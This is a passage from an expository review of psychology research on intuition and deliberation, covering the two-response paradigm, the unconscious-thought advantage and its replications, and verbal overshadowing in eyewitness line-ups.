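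A higher threshold could also explain why the reflective group was slower and more accurate. Forst and Glöckner doubt that it fully explains the result, because the reflective group was no more confident and earlier research suggests that people reinterpret evidence while deciding instead of just adding it up. But Forst and Glöckner did not fit a drift-diffusion model to their data, so the comparison does not rule that model out. They also accept that tasks which require a sequence of steps may call for a different process. One process is most likely to be enough in tasks like theirs, where participants saw all the relevant information at once.

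### When thinking changes the evidence

The drift-diffusion model takes the direction of the evidence as given. That is reasonable for moving dots, since staring at them longer doesn't change which way they move. Ratcliff and colleagues intend the model for decisions that take a second or two, not for long deliberation about which car to buy or candidate to choose, where people can find new considerations. Someone who has been comparing the numbers of red marbles may realize that proportions matter, and *v* then changes from negative to positive.

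Something similar happens even in very quick judgments. People who must judge early whether "a bird is a robin" is true mostly say it is, because birds and robins are closely associated. With slightly more time, most people say it is false because they have noticed that the sentence reverses the relation.

Extending the earlier numbers, suppose *v* is −0.5 for the first 2 units of time and 0.5 after that, and that people have to answer at a set moment. Accuracy is 24% at 2 units, 50% at 4 and 76% at 8. A researcher would conclude that thinking hurts if they compared no delay with a delay of 2 units, but that it helps if they used a delay of 8. If people could instead answer whenever they liked and had a low threshold, many would answer before *v* changed.

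Recovery can be faster than in this example, where the early, misleading evidence stays in the total and later evidence has to outweigh it. A person who sees that they were comparing the wrong thing can throw out the old total and start again. The change can also be for the worse, as when someone who begins with sound evidence starts to look only for reasons to believe what they want to be true.

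## How often deliberation corrects a first answer

According to the standard dual-process account, people normally solve problems such as the bat and ball by correction, which means noticing that their first answer is wrong and replacing it with the right one. For decades there was little direct evidence for this. Correct answers to such problems tend to be slower than wrong ones, but Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, point out that slow solvers may have started on the right calculation immediately, without ever thinking of the tempting answer. Frederick saw the tempting answer to the bat and ball, 10 cents, crossed out on some of his answer sheets, but did not report how many.

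To measure how often deliberation corrects a first answer, researchers have to record both the first and final answers. In the two-response paradigm, which the psychologist Valerie Thompson and colleagues used in 2011, people answer a problem as fast as they can, then think about it for as long as they like before giving a final answer.

### One problem, two answers

Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, used this method with trivia questions that they had altered to contain a mistake. One asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. People usually say two, although the man with the Ark was Noah. Each trial had five steps:

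1. A grid of nine squares appears for 2 seconds, with crosses in four of them, and the person memorizes the pattern.
2. The question appears with four options: "two", "three", "don't know" and a statement that the question can't be answered in this form, which is the right choice. The person has 5 seconds to pick one.
3. The person rates their confidence in that answer from 0 to 100.
4. The person picks out the memorized pattern from a set of four.
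5. The question comes back. With nothing to memorize and no time limit, the person gives a final answer and rates their confidence again.

The pattern and the deadline are meant to keep the person from deliberating. The researchers discard trials on which the person misses the deadline or forgets the pattern. They choose the deadline by first testing the questions on other people. Without a time limit, people who gave the right answer to the altered questions took 7.2 seconds on average. Bago and De Neys used shorter problems. They asked some people only to read each problem and click on any answer, which took just under 3 seconds, then gave others 3 seconds to solve it.

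Beucler and colleagues found no sign that people stick to their first answer just to look consistent, which would make correction seem rarer than it is. Final answers were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 63.9% in a separate group who answered only once, without a time limit.

A trial's first and final answers can combine in four ways: wrong-wrong, wrong-right, right-wrong or right-right. Only wrong-right is a correction. If 58 of 100 trials are wrong-wrong, 10 wrong-right, 2 right-wrong and 30 right-right, deliberation raises accuracy from 32% to 40%. But 30 of the 40 correct final answers, or 75%, were correct from the start.

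In the same trials, people corrected 10 of the 68 wrong first answers, or 15%. This is the chance that thinking again will correct a wrong first answer, whereas the 75% describes how people who ended up right got there, so either figure can be high while the other is low.

### How many answers changed

The invented numbers are close to real ones. Bago and De Neys tested 419 people in four experiments, using two kinds of problem. In one, people learned that a group contained 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and that a member picked at random was strong. The numbers make an engineer far more likely, even though "strong" suggests a boxer. In the other, people judged whether a conclusion followed logically from two premises. For example, "roses are flowers" doesn't follow from "all flowers need water" and "roses need water", but it is tempting to accept because it is true.

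In *Intuitive Insight*, Beucler and De Neys used word puzzles. They showed people three words, such as "river", "note" and "account", and asked for a fourth that forms a compound with each ("bank"). The table covers these experiments and the ones with altered trivia questions like the one about Moses.

| Task | First answers correct | Final answers correct | Correct final answers that were correct from the start | Wrong first answers that people corrected |
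|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and boxers | 33% | 40% | 75% | 15% |
| Logical conclusions | 46% | 48% | 88% | 11% |
| Altered trivia, 5 seconds | 20% | 36% | 46% | 21% |
| Altered trivia, 4 seconds and a harder pattern | 13% | 34% | 28% | 26% |
| Word puzzles, 8 seconds | 48% | 65% | 73% | at least 32% |
| Word puzzles, 6 seconds and a harder pattern | 50% | 67% | 71% | at least 33% |

For the trivia and the word puzzles, the fourth column is the average of each person's share, so it can't be calculated exactly from the accuracy figures. The minimums in the last column assume that nobody switched from a right answer to a wrong one on a word puzzle.

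Accuracy rose in every experiment, but in the first four rows people left between 74% and 89% of their wrong first answers uncorrected. The gain on logical conclusions was tiny, partly because people changed about three right answers to wrong ones for every five mistakes they corrected. On the trivia questions, they hardly ever changed a right answer to a wrong one.

Corrections were most common on the word puzzles, probably because a wrong word is easy to spot. Someone who thinks of "boat" for "river, note, account" can see that "boat note" is not a word. The answer "boxer" doesn't look wrong in this way. Deliberation also mattered more on the harder puzzles. On the hardest tenth, only about 30% of the correct final answers in the first experiment had come immediately.

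People may also correct themselves more often in some experiments than in others, even on the same problem. De Neys reports that people who solve the bat-and-ball problem and other classic puzzles often have the right answer immediately. But in a small pilot study, Lawson, Larrick and Soll told people to answer quickly, without setting a deadline, and only 8 of 88 solved a bat-and-ball problem on their first try. On their second try 28 did, so at least 20 of those 28 had corrected a wrong first answer.

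### Were the first answers really intuitive?

Some of the right first answers may have been guesses. On a question with two options, a person who guesses and then keeps that answer will be right both times in half of trials. Bago and De Neys reply that people were not clicking at random, because their first answers were right 93% of the time on problems without the trap, such as one with 995 boxers and 5 engineers. About 60% of people also had the same outcome, such as being right both times, on every problem of this kind that contained a trap.

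This reply is convincing for the engineers and boxers but less so for the logical conclusions. First answers to those problems were right 77% of the time when there was no trap and 46% of the time when there was one, and the second figure is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Only 35% of people had the same outcome throughout. The 88% in the table is therefore its least reliable figure. Guessing can't explain the results for the word puzzles, because people had to type in a word of their own.

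A more serious objection is that people may have deliberated a little before their first answer. If so, making deliberation harder should reduce the number of right first answers. Bago and De Neys compared people who were only told to be quick with others who also had a deadline, a pattern to remember or both. Right-right trials were no less common with these added constraints. In the word puzzles, cutting the deadline from 8 seconds to 6 and using a harder pattern also made almost no difference.

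With the trivia questions, however, the share of correct final answers that had been correct from the start fell from 46% to 28% when Beucler and colleagues ran a second experiment that cut the deadline from 5 seconds to 4 and had people memorize five dots in a grid of sixteen squares. First answers to unaltered questions were still right 86% of the time, down from 89%, so the harsher conditions had not simply stopped people from reading properly. Some of the correct first answers in the first experiment therefore probably depended on brief deliberation. Given more time, people in the second experiment reached nearly the same final accuracy as those in the first.

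De Neys concedes that no experiment can rule the objection out. There is no theory of how much time or effort counts as deliberation, so a critic can always say that the conditions should have been a little harsher. He also points out that supporters of the standard account had relied on the same methods. If time pressure and mental load block deliberation well enough to show that it matters, experiments that use them should also be able to show that people can sometimes answer correctly without it.

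That seems fair, but "intuitive" then includes answers that may have involved some deliberation. Eight seconds is a long time for a word puzzle, and people with no deadline gave a quarter of their correct answers within 7.5 seconds. Beucler and De Neys therefore conclude that people often solve the puzzles without *extended* deliberation, which is safer than claiming they use none.

Discarded trials could also have skewed the results. In the harsher word-puzzle experiment, Beucler and De Neys dropped 37% of trials. If people missed the deadline mainly on hard puzzles, dropping those trials would make first answers look better than they were. When the researchers instead counted missed deadlines as wrong first answers, the share of solutions that people had found at once fell only slightly.

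Conversely, people may not deliberate when they get the chance. Thompson and colleagues noticed that people spent little time on their second answers, so a low rate of correction may reflect a lack of effort and not only how little deliberation helps.

### The smart intuitor

De Neys uses these findings to argue against an assumption he calls exclusivity, that people can reach some answers only through deliberation, not intuition. The standard account relies on this assumption to explain why so many people fail trick problems. It looks wrong as an absolute claim, because even in the hardest trivia experiment, 13% of first answers were correct, and people were highly confident in them.

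De Neys goes further and says that people rarely need deliberation to reach the answer that supposedly requires it. He extends this claim to moral dilemmas, and researchers have also applied dual-process theories to news headlines. His claim fits most of the results in the table, but not those from the altered trivia questions with a 4-second limit or the pilot study of the bat-and-ball problem. In both, most people who ended up right had started out wrong.

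People with higher cognitive ability do better on trick problems, and psychologists used to take this as evidence that they are better at catching their mistakes. Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys proposed in 2020 that many of these people are instead "smart intuitors", whose first answers are often right. Beucler and De Neys cite that work as evidence that cognitive capacity predicts right first answers better than it predicts corrections.

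Beucler and De Neys infer from the word puzzles that right first answers come from quick associations in memory, although their evidence is correlational and can't prove it. People solved a puzzle at once more often when the solution was close in meaning to the three words, as "fire" is to "extinguisher", "truck" and "camp". In the second experiment, they also spent three minutes naming animals. Those whose lists ranged more widely in meaning solved more puzzles at once (a correlation of 0.32) but didn't correct more mistakes.

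It is less clear what people are responding to when they get a logic problem right at once. Beucler and De Neys mention experiments suggesting that people may be picking up on surface features that happen to agree with logic. People who did this would do well on the researchers' problems but fail on problems where those features suggested a wrong answer, so their right first answers would not show that they had grasped the logic.

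### Doubt without correction

People who get a trick problem wrong often seem to sense that something is wrong. Researchers study this by comparing trick problems with versions that have no trick. In the first trivia experiment, people who fell for an altered question rated their confidence in their first answer at 72 out of 100, compared with 90 when they correctly answered an unaltered question. The gap was nearly as large with the shorter deadline and the harder memory task.

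Psychologists call this conflict detection. De Neys reports that people who give the wrong answer usually also take longer over problems with a trap, though some studies have found no such effect. Their lower confidence suggests that, contrary to the standard account, they have some sense that another answer is worth considering. But it doesn't show that "Noah" had come to mind, because the question may just have sounded slightly unfamiliar.

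Doubt seems to help make people think again. Bago and De Neys found that people who changed their answer had been less confident in it at first, and took longer over the second one. But their initial confidence was still fairly high, at 72, and most people who gave a wrong answer kept it. In the word puzzles, people who were less confident in a wrong first answer were no more likely to correct it, perhaps because they couldn't find a better one.

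### When people know they are wrong

In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024) gave 4,407 people eight problems like those in Frederick's test. One asked how long 40 elves need to wrap 40 gifts if 30 elves wrap 30 gifts in 30 minutes. The answer is 30 minutes, though 40 is tempting. People solved 2.7 of the eight problems on average. Later, the researchers told them which answers were wrong, so they didn't need to doubt their answers on their own, and let them try again. The average rose to 3.9.

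Even when people knew exactly where they had gone wrong, they corrected only 1.2 of their 5.3 mistakes, or a little under a quarter. Some may not have tried very hard, since they were taking a long online survey. But the result is hard to reconcile with Frederick's view that people who avoid the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball problem will almost always find the right one. Many people evidently couldn't work out the answer, at least not with the effort they were willing to make.

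Meyer and colleagues nevertheless argue that the test measures more than mathematical skill. Scores from the first attempt better predicted how people chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, and between safe and risky options, while scores that included the second attempt better predicted numerical skill. This would be expected if the first attempt depends partly on whether people stop to check, and the second mostly on whether they can do the mathematics.

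### Slowing down and knowing the rule

The main experiment by Lawson, Larrick and Soll had 1,706 participants, and De Neys describes it as one of the largest on reasoning bias. Each person worked through 12 statistical problems, most of which had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, people read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who cares about social justice. Many then judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

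The researchers randomly assigned people to different instructions. Those who had to give the first answer that came to mind got 52% right, and those who had to reflect deeply got 62%. A third group, who could answer at their own pace, got 59%. Most of the 10-point gap between the first two groups therefore came from hurrying. The 3-point benefit of extra reflection was so small that it was statistically significant in only some of the analyses.

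At least a day earlier, everyone had answered simpler questions that tested whether they knew the rule behind each problem. For the Linda problem, one question asked whether a woman's car was more likely to be green or to be green and have Bluetooth speakers. Among people who worked at their own pace, those who missed both questions about a rule solved 27% of the matching problems, while those who got both right solved 69%. Not all of this 42-point difference comes from knowing the rule, because people who know one statistical rule tend to know others and to be good at such problems generally. Scores on questions about unrelated rules were also associated with a difference of about 31 points.

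Lawson, Larrick and Soll found no sign that the instruction to reflect helped mainly the people who knew the relevant rule, even though someone who doesn't know a rule can't apply it by thinking for longer, and may only apply a bad one more thoroughly. They did find that people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test gained more from knowing the rule. A habit of checking may be more useful than an instruction to think deeply, although people with high scores on that test differ from others in many ways besides their habits.

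### Finding the reason for a right answer

Deliberation can still help people who were right from the start, because many of them can't explain their answer. Someone solving the bat-and-ball problem may know at once that the ball costs 5 cents without being able to say that the two prices have to differ by $1. To justify the answer, they have to put into words a principle they may have used without thinking about it.

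In *System 2 and Cognitive transparency*, Beauvais, Voudouri and colleagues compared how people explained their hurried and unhurried answers to the bat-and-ball problem, problems like the one about engineers and boxers, and choices between risky options. They counted an explanation as sound only if it referred to the right logical principle. Sound explanations were more common after unhurried answers in two of the three tasks. The researchers take this as a sign that deliberation helps people understand the reasons behind their intuitions.

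Lucky guesses could also explain part of the difference. People in a hurry probably guess more often, and someone who guessed right has no reasoning to report. But a lucky guess is less likely on the bat-and-ball problem, if people have to come up with the price themselves, than on a choice between two options. Everyone had unlimited time to explain their answer, so people who had answered in a hurry could still have worked out why they were right, but many didn't.

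## Whether distraction beats deliberation in complex choices

In 2004 the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis proposed that people make complex choices, such as choosing an apartment, where there are many facts to weigh, better if they look over the options, do something unrelated for a few minutes and then decide without deliberating. Psychologists call this claimed benefit the unconscious-thought advantage. The idea spread quickly, and in 2006 BBC News reported it and advised decision-makers in the headline to sleep on it.

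### The theory and the task

Dijksterhuis and Nordgren (2006), in *A Theory of Unconscious Thought*, define unconscious thought as thinking about a task while attending to something else. They argue that it has a far larger capacity than conscious thought. In their account, people can keep only about seven items in mind, so someone deliberating about four apartments will consider a few features and give them too much weight. They cite estimates that consciousness handles 10 to 60 bits of information per second and the whole human system about 11 million, though they warn against taking the figures literally. A bigger problem is that about 10 million of those bits belong to vision, and being able to process what we see doesn't mean we can compare apartments.

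According to unconscious thought theory, distraction helps with only some decisions. Unconscious thought can't follow rules, so it can't work out 13 × 14. It also treats a rent of €595 as practically the same as one of €605, even if the person can't pay more than €600. The theory therefore predicts that deliberation works well for simple choices but less well as the amount of information grows, while choices made after distraction stay about equally good.

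In the standard experiment, people read about four apartments or cars, each with 12 features. The 48 features, such as a balcony or an unfriendly landlord, usually appear on a screen one at a time for a few seconds each. The researchers give one option more good features than the others and count it as the best. One group then thinks about the options for three or four minutes, relying on memory because the features are no longer on the screen. Another group spends the same time on a puzzle or a demanding memory task meant to keep them from thinking about the options. Some experiments add a third group that chooses immediately.

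### From the first findings to the 2015 test

In one of the 2004 experiments, 59% of the distracted group chose the best apartment, compared with 47% of those who deliberated and 36% of those who chose immediately. Each group had about 30 people, so the gap between distraction and deliberation was only three or four people. In *The unconscious thought advantage*, Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012) calculated that this gap could not have been statistically significant.

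The best-known result came from a 2006 experiment on choosing cars. After distraction, 60% of people chose the best car, compared with 25% after deliberation, the rate expected from picking at random. When each car had just four features, the people who deliberated did well, as the theory predicts. But Rey, Goldstein and Perruchet (2009), in *Does unconscious thought improve complex decision making?*, pointed out the need for a group that chose immediately, which the experiment lacked. Without one, nobody can tell whether distraction helped or deliberation did harm.

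Dijksterhuis and his colleagues also interviewed shoppers in Amsterdam and phoned them a few weeks later. At IKEA, where people mostly buy furniture, those who had thought less about their purchase were happier with it. At a department store where people mostly buy clothes and accessories, those who had thought more were happier. But nobody assigned the shoppers to think more or less, and some may have thought longer about a sofa because none really suited them.

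Acker (2008), in *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, repeated the car experiment with 98 Australian students, who rated each car out of 10. Those who deliberated rated the best car 2.6 points above the worst, compared with 1.2 points for those who were distracted. The theory predicts the opposite, though the ratings varied too much for a firm conclusion.

Acker then combined 17 experiments with 888 participants. On average, distracted people did better by 0.25 standard deviations, but the confidence interval included zero. Only five experiments had statistically significant results. All five favoured distraction, and they had the largest effects and the smallest samples. Apart from Acker's own experiment, the contrary results came from studies not yet published, so anyone who read only the published work would have seen only support for the theory.

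In 2011, the theory's supporters Strick, Dijksterhuis and colleagues answered with a larger meta-analysis, which found an average advantage for distraction of 0.218 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.130 to 0.307). They argued that the advantage appears only under certain conditions. In their data, it was larger when the choice was complex and people tried to form an overall impression of each option. It was also larger when the features appeared quickly, with pictures and grouped by option, and when the distraction was a short word-search puzzle.

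Two of these conditions fit the theory poorly. In the 2011 analysis, distraction had a larger advantage over deliberation when the distracting task was a word search than when it was anagrams. Acker had wondered whether his own experiment failed because he used a word search, which he thought less likely than anagrams to encourage unconscious thought. The advantage was also larger when the period of distraction was short, whereas Dijksterhuis and Nordgren had reported that people chose better after 7 minutes of distraction than after 2, as they should if they are thinking unconsciously throughout.

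Nieuwenstein and van Rijn tested the recommended conditions on 48 students and found no significant difference between distraction and deliberation. They then made the choice harder, with five options and 15 features each, which should have favoured distraction. Instead, the students did better after deliberating, although the difference fell just short of significance.

The largest test was by Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*. They recruited 399 students at the University of Amsterdam, where Dijksterhuis had run the original experiments, and again followed the 2011 recommendations. Each student chose one of four cars and one of four apartments, making one choice after deliberating and the other after three minutes of word searches. The best option had nine good features, two others had six, and the worst had three. The students chose the best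 option 58.2% of the time after deliberation and 61.9% after distraction, a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Experiment | People per condition | Chose the best option after deliberation | Chose the best option after distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartments, 2004 | about 30 | 47% | 59% |
| Cars, 2006 | about 20 | 25% | 60% |
| Recommended conditions, 2012 | 48 | 52% | 63% |
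| Harder choices, 2012 | 24 | 46% | 21% |
| Recommended conditions, 2015 | 399 | 58% | 62% |

Nieuwenstein and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. They compared the hypothesis that distraction has no advantage with the hypothesis that supporters might have held after six of their own experiments, in which 62% of distracted people and 31% of those who deliberated chose correctly. The Bayes factor was 7.83 in favour of no advantage, so someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 89% confident that there is no advantage.

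That figure would be lower if the supporters had expected only a small advantage. The difference of 3.7 percentage points has a margin of error of about 7 points. The 2015 study therefore rules out the huge advantage reported in the early experiments, but not an advantage of a few points.

### Why small experiments misled people

In most of these experiments, each person makes a single choice, which is a poor guide to how well that person usually chooses. The two conditions also contain different people, so distraction will seem to improve choices if chance puts more attentive people or more car enthusiasts in the distracted group.

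Suppose half of all people pick the best car whatever they do beforehand. With 20 people per group, the two groups' success rates will typically differ by about 16 percentage points by chance, and the gap has to reach about 31 points to be statistically significant. With 200 per group, a typical chance gap is 5 points, and 10 points is enough for significance.

If there is no real effect, small and large experiments alike give a significant result about 5% of the time. But in a small experiment, the apparent effect has to be large to be significant. Small experiments also seldom detect modest effects that are real, so a larger share of their significant results are false alarms. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn probably found one such false alarm in an unplanned analysis of their four experiments. The 40 men chose correctly 61% of the time after deliberation and 36% after distraction, while the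 women did slightly better after distraction. This difference did not reappear in a 2015 study that included 130 men.

Selective publication makes the problem worse. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggest that journal editors find a benefit of distraction more newsworthy than a benefit of deliberation. Editors may also reject a small study that contradicts a published effect because of its size, even if the original study was no larger.

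To look for such selection, Nieuwenstein and colleagues drew a funnel plot of 61 effects, which shows the size of each effect against the precision of the study. Without selection, the points should form a symmetrical funnel, with small studies scattered widely on both sides of the true effect and large ones clustered around it. But many small studies favoured distraction, and few equally small ones favoured deliberation by as much. Twelve effects significantly favoured distraction, four significantly favoured deliberation and 45 were not significant. The most precise studies showed either no significant difference or an advantage for deliberation.

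The average advantage for distraction was 0.15 standard deviations, which was statistically significant. A standard correction that adds studies apparently missing from the funnel plot reduced this to 0.018 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.14). The correction assumes that missing studies made the plot lopsided, so the corrected figure is an informed guess, but it fits the 2015 experiment well.

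The Replication Index blog post *Unconscious Thought Theory in Decline* reports another sign of selection. In 44 articles on the subject, 64% of the test results were statistically significant, although the studies appeared to have only about a 30% chance of producing such results. This is only a rough check, because a computer program collected the results and included many that did not test the theory.

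### Doctors, and the evidence since 2020

Some researchers had recommended unconscious thought for medical decisions too. In the first study to support this, clinical psychology students diagnosed two patients from written descriptions and did better after four minutes of puzzles than after four minutes of thought. Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks (2015), in *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect*, combined this study with the three later ones they could find. The average advantage for distraction was 0.14 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.43. Distraction seemed to make experts slightly worse and novices slightly better, although supporters had suggested that experts benefit most. Neither effect was clearly different from zero, and the analysis included only four studies.

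The most substantial recent replication gave the theory some support. *A Fresh Look at the Unconscious Thought Effect* (Steindorf, Rummel and Boywitt, 2021) reported three experiments in which 822 participants rated four apartments. Distraction led to better judgments than deliberation in the first experiment. In the second, it did so only when people were not interrupted during the distraction to be asked what they were thinking about. The third and largest experiment found no advantage for distraction. Across all three, people who did an easy, uninterrupted distracting task did 0.15 standard deviations better than those who deliberated. On the 10-point scale, the distracted people rated the best apartment 2.7 points above the worst, compared with 2.3 points for those who deliberated.

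Distraction may therefore have a small advantage over three minutes of enforced deliberation, but this would not show that people had been thinking unconsciously. In the second experiment, distracted participants did not do significantly better than those who rated the apartments as soon as they had read about them.

### Thirty seconds or three minutes

People seldom deliberate for a fixed time in real life. The original researchers gave participants several minutes because most people in earlier tests had said three or four minutes was enough, but nobody had shown that they needed that long. Nieuwenstein and colleagues let half of their students deliberate for as long as they liked, and these students took 23 seconds on average. The others had to wait three minutes and estimated that they had needed 37 seconds. In earlier experiments, average times for a first choice ranged from 33 to 49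 seconds. People who must deliberate for three minutes evidently do other things for much of that time. Steindorf and colleagues' participants said they spent about half of their deliberation time thinking about unrelated matters.

The long wait might itself worsen choices, which would make distraction look good by comparison. In experiments with lotteries, John Payne and colleagues found that people chose better when they set their own pace. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn saw the same pattern across two of their experiments, where 84% of first choices after self-paced deliberation were right, compared with 54% after a fixed three minutes. But these were small groups from separate experiments. When Nieuwenstein and colleagues randomly assigned 399 students to the two arrangements, 56.9% chose correctly at their own pace and 59.4% after the fixed wait, a difference that was not significant. Making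 people wait seems pointless in this task, but the evidence that it does harm is weak.

### Taking a break from a problem

The advice to sleep on it is also popular with people stuck on a problem. Psychologists call a period away from an unsolved problem incubation. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren report that researchers at first had trouble producing its benefits in the laboratory, but later experiments found some. These experiments used insight problems, which people tend to solve by suddenly seeing them differently. People who took a break filled with another task were more likely to solve the problems than people who didn't.

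The usual explanation for why breaks help is that they give people time to forget wrong ideas, which doesn't require unconscious thinking. A chess player, for example, may be stuck because they keep pursuing the wrong idea. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren argue that this explanation is incomplete, because Newton could not have explained gravity just by forgetting bad ideas. He also had to construct a good one, but he could have done so consciously after forgetting the bad ones. People also think consciously about a problem during breaks. Steindorf and colleagues' participants spent about 11% of the easy distraction period thinking about the apartments.

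Dijksterhuis also tested whether distraction makes people more creative. He and Teun Meurs asked people to invent pasta names, giving five examples that ended in "i". People who had deliberated mostly kept to that ending, while distracted people strayed from it more often. The distracted group didn't produce more names, and the test measured how unusual the names were, not how good.

Even strong evidence for incubation would lend little support to the claim about cars and apartments. Someone stuck on a puzzle needs a new idea, and a break may help them let go of a bad one, whereas someone choosing among four cars already has all the facts and has to combine them. Acker left incubation studies out of his meta-analysis for this reason. In a recent defence of the theory, *Deliberation-Without-Attention in Solving Insight & Analytic Problems*, Tidikis and Stenson (2023) argue that critics have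 paid too little attention to the type of problem and the distracting task. But they studied problem-solving, so their work is more directly relevant to incubation than to choices between products.

### What deliberation added

These studies do not establish that deliberation improves complex choices. Acker also compared deliberation with choosing immediately across 13 data sets and found an advantage of only 0.08 standard deviations, which was not significant. Steindorf and colleagues found no significant difference either. The 2015 study had no group that chose immediately, so it can't show whether the students gained anything from deliberating. Vadillo and colleagues noted that deliberation did not consistently improve medical decisions.

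FABBS's *Think, Blink, or Sleep on It* (2019), a summary from a federation of scientific societies, describes a review by Marlène Abadie and Laurent Waroquier that is less favourable to immediate choice. They concluded that snap decisions on complex matters are often the least likely to leave people satisfied, and that whether deliberation or distraction works better depends on the information people have and the question they face. This does not contradict the other findings, which concern how often people picked the option with the most good features.

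Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggest that people decide while they are still reading about the options, and that distracted people then remember their decision while those who deliberate look for reasons to keep it. This would explain why deliberating or being distracted for the next few minutes makes so little difference. It also fits one of the medical studies, in which doctors could deliberate for as long as they needed and typically took only 7 seconds.

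These experiments also test an unusually difficult kind of deliberation. A person choosing a real apartment can write down the rents, cross out the apartments they can't afford and revisit the others. The participants had to recall 48 statements that had each appeared for a few seconds, and more thinking could not recover the ones they had forgotten. Ben Newell and colleagues did let some people consult the information while they deliberated. Acker left that group out of his analysis but judged that including it would have made little difference.

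## When putting a judgment into words makes it worse

Thinking about cars or apartments for three minutes seems to make little difference to what people choose, but putting a judgment into words may make it worse. In 1990 the psychologists Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported that people who had described a face were worse at recognizing it afterwards, an effect they called verbal overshadowing. Psychologists have since made similar claims about wine, posters and strawberry jam.

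### The bank robber

In the original experiment, people watched a 44-second film of a staged bank robbery and then did an unrelated task for 20 minutes. Some then spent five minutes describing the robber in writing, while others listed American states and their capitals. Finally, everyone looked at a line-up of eight photographs that included the robber, and either picked someone or said he wasn't there. Of the people who had listed capitals, 64% picked the robber, compared with 39% of those who had described him.

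Police routinely ask witnesses for descriptions, so a 25-point loss would be alarming. Later studies usually found smaller effects and sometimes none. To settle the matter, Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report: Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990)*, repeated the experiment in many laboratories at once. The first instructions mistakenly put the description straight after the film, before the 20-minute task instead of after it. Schooler (2014), in *Turning the Lens*, recalls that he checked these instructions without noticing the change. He later noticed it, and before anyone had analysed the first results, the organizers agreed to run a second round in the original order.

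| | Picked the robber without describing him | Picked the robber after describing him | Difference, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990, description after 20 minutes | 64% | 39% | 25 |
| 1990, description straight after the film | 71% | 49% | 22 |
| 2014, description straight after the film, 31 laboratories | 55% | 51% | 4 (1 to 7) |
| 2014, description after 20 minutes, 22 laboratories | 54% | 38% | 16 (12 to 20) |

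The effect is therefore real, but smaller than first reported and sensitive to timing. The psychologist Rolf Zwaan, whose laboratory took part, notes that no laboratory had a clear result on its own in the first round. Anyone who had only counted successes would have concluded that the effect did not exist. Daniel Simons, who edited the replication, concluded in APS's *First-of-Its-Kind Registered Replication Report Examines Verbal Overshadowing Effect* that earlier samples had been too small to detect the effect reliably.

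The two rounds can't show which delay matters, because in the second round people both waited longer before describing the robber and saw the line-up immediately afterward. Real witnesses rarely give a description within seconds of the crime or see a line-up within seconds of giving one, so it isn't obvious which round is closer to police work.

### Worse memory or more caution

All of these line-ups contained the robber. Mickes and Wixted (2015), in *On the applied implications of the "Verbal Overshadowing Effect"*, point out that researchers can't tell from such line-ups whether people who describe a face remember it less well or just become more reluctant to pick anyone. The first would be a loss of discrimination and the second a change in response bias, as defined earlier for news headlines. To tell them apart, researchers also need line-ups without the culprit.

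In 2004, Clare and Lewandowsky used lineups with and without the culprit. When the culprit was present, 63% of the people who had described him picked him, compared with 80% of those who hadn't. When he was absent, 48% of the describers wrongly picked somebody, compared with 77% of the others. We would expect both results if describing a face made people more cautious about picking anyone. When the researchers took away the option of picking nobody, describing the face did no harm. Their explanation was that people who struggle to describe a face realize how hard it will be to recognize.

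A court wants to know how far to trust a witness who has picked the suspect. Mickes and Wixted calculated from these data that people who hadn't described the culprit picked a guilty suspect about 6 times as often as an innocent one, compared with about 8 times for people who had. If describing the culprit only made witnesses more cautious, an identification would deserve slightly more weight after a description.

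In *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes (2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,880 people, using the original film. Two experiments used line-ups, and the other two showed people a single photograph and asked whether it was the robber. The table gives the results for single photographs, with *d′* (discrimination) and *c* (response bias) calculated from the percentages using the formulas given earlier. A higher *c* means more reluctance to say yes.

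| | Said yes to the robber | Said yes to an innocent man | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the film: no description | 65% | 29% | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| Straight after the film: description | 57% | 18% | 1.09 | 0.37 |
| After 20 minutes: no description | 68% | 25% | 1.14 | 0.10 |
| After 20 minutes: description | 43% | 17% | 0.78 | 0.57 |

Describing the robber made people more cautious at both times, but it reduced discrimination only after the delay. The line-up experiments showed the same pattern, with discrimination falling significantly when people gave the description after 20 minutes but not when they gave it immediately. Even after the delay, the describers who were most confident in picking a suspect from the line-up were right 91% of the time, compared with 95% for people who had given no description, and this difference was not significant.

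A later study found that describing a thief made witnesses more cautious about picking anyone from a lineup. Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues (2022), in *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses*, showed 2,000 people a new film of a man stealing a handbag from a parked car, and used the 20-minute delay. Describing the thief cut correct identifications from 60% to 44% among people aged 18 to 30, and from 37% to 20% among people aged 60 and over. It also cut the estimated rate at which they picked an innocent suspect, from about 6% to between 3% and 4% in both groups. The describers were slightly worse at telling the thief from innocent suspects, but the difference was not significant in either group.

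It therefore seems well established that describing a face shortly before a line-up makes people less willing to pick anyone. It is less certain whether it also makes them worse at telling the right face from the wrong ones. Smith and Flowe (2015), in *ROC analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect*, found that it did. But Holdstock and colleagues' study and the four experiments before it each used only one film and one culprit, so the results may disagree because the faces differed.

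### What the words might do to the memory

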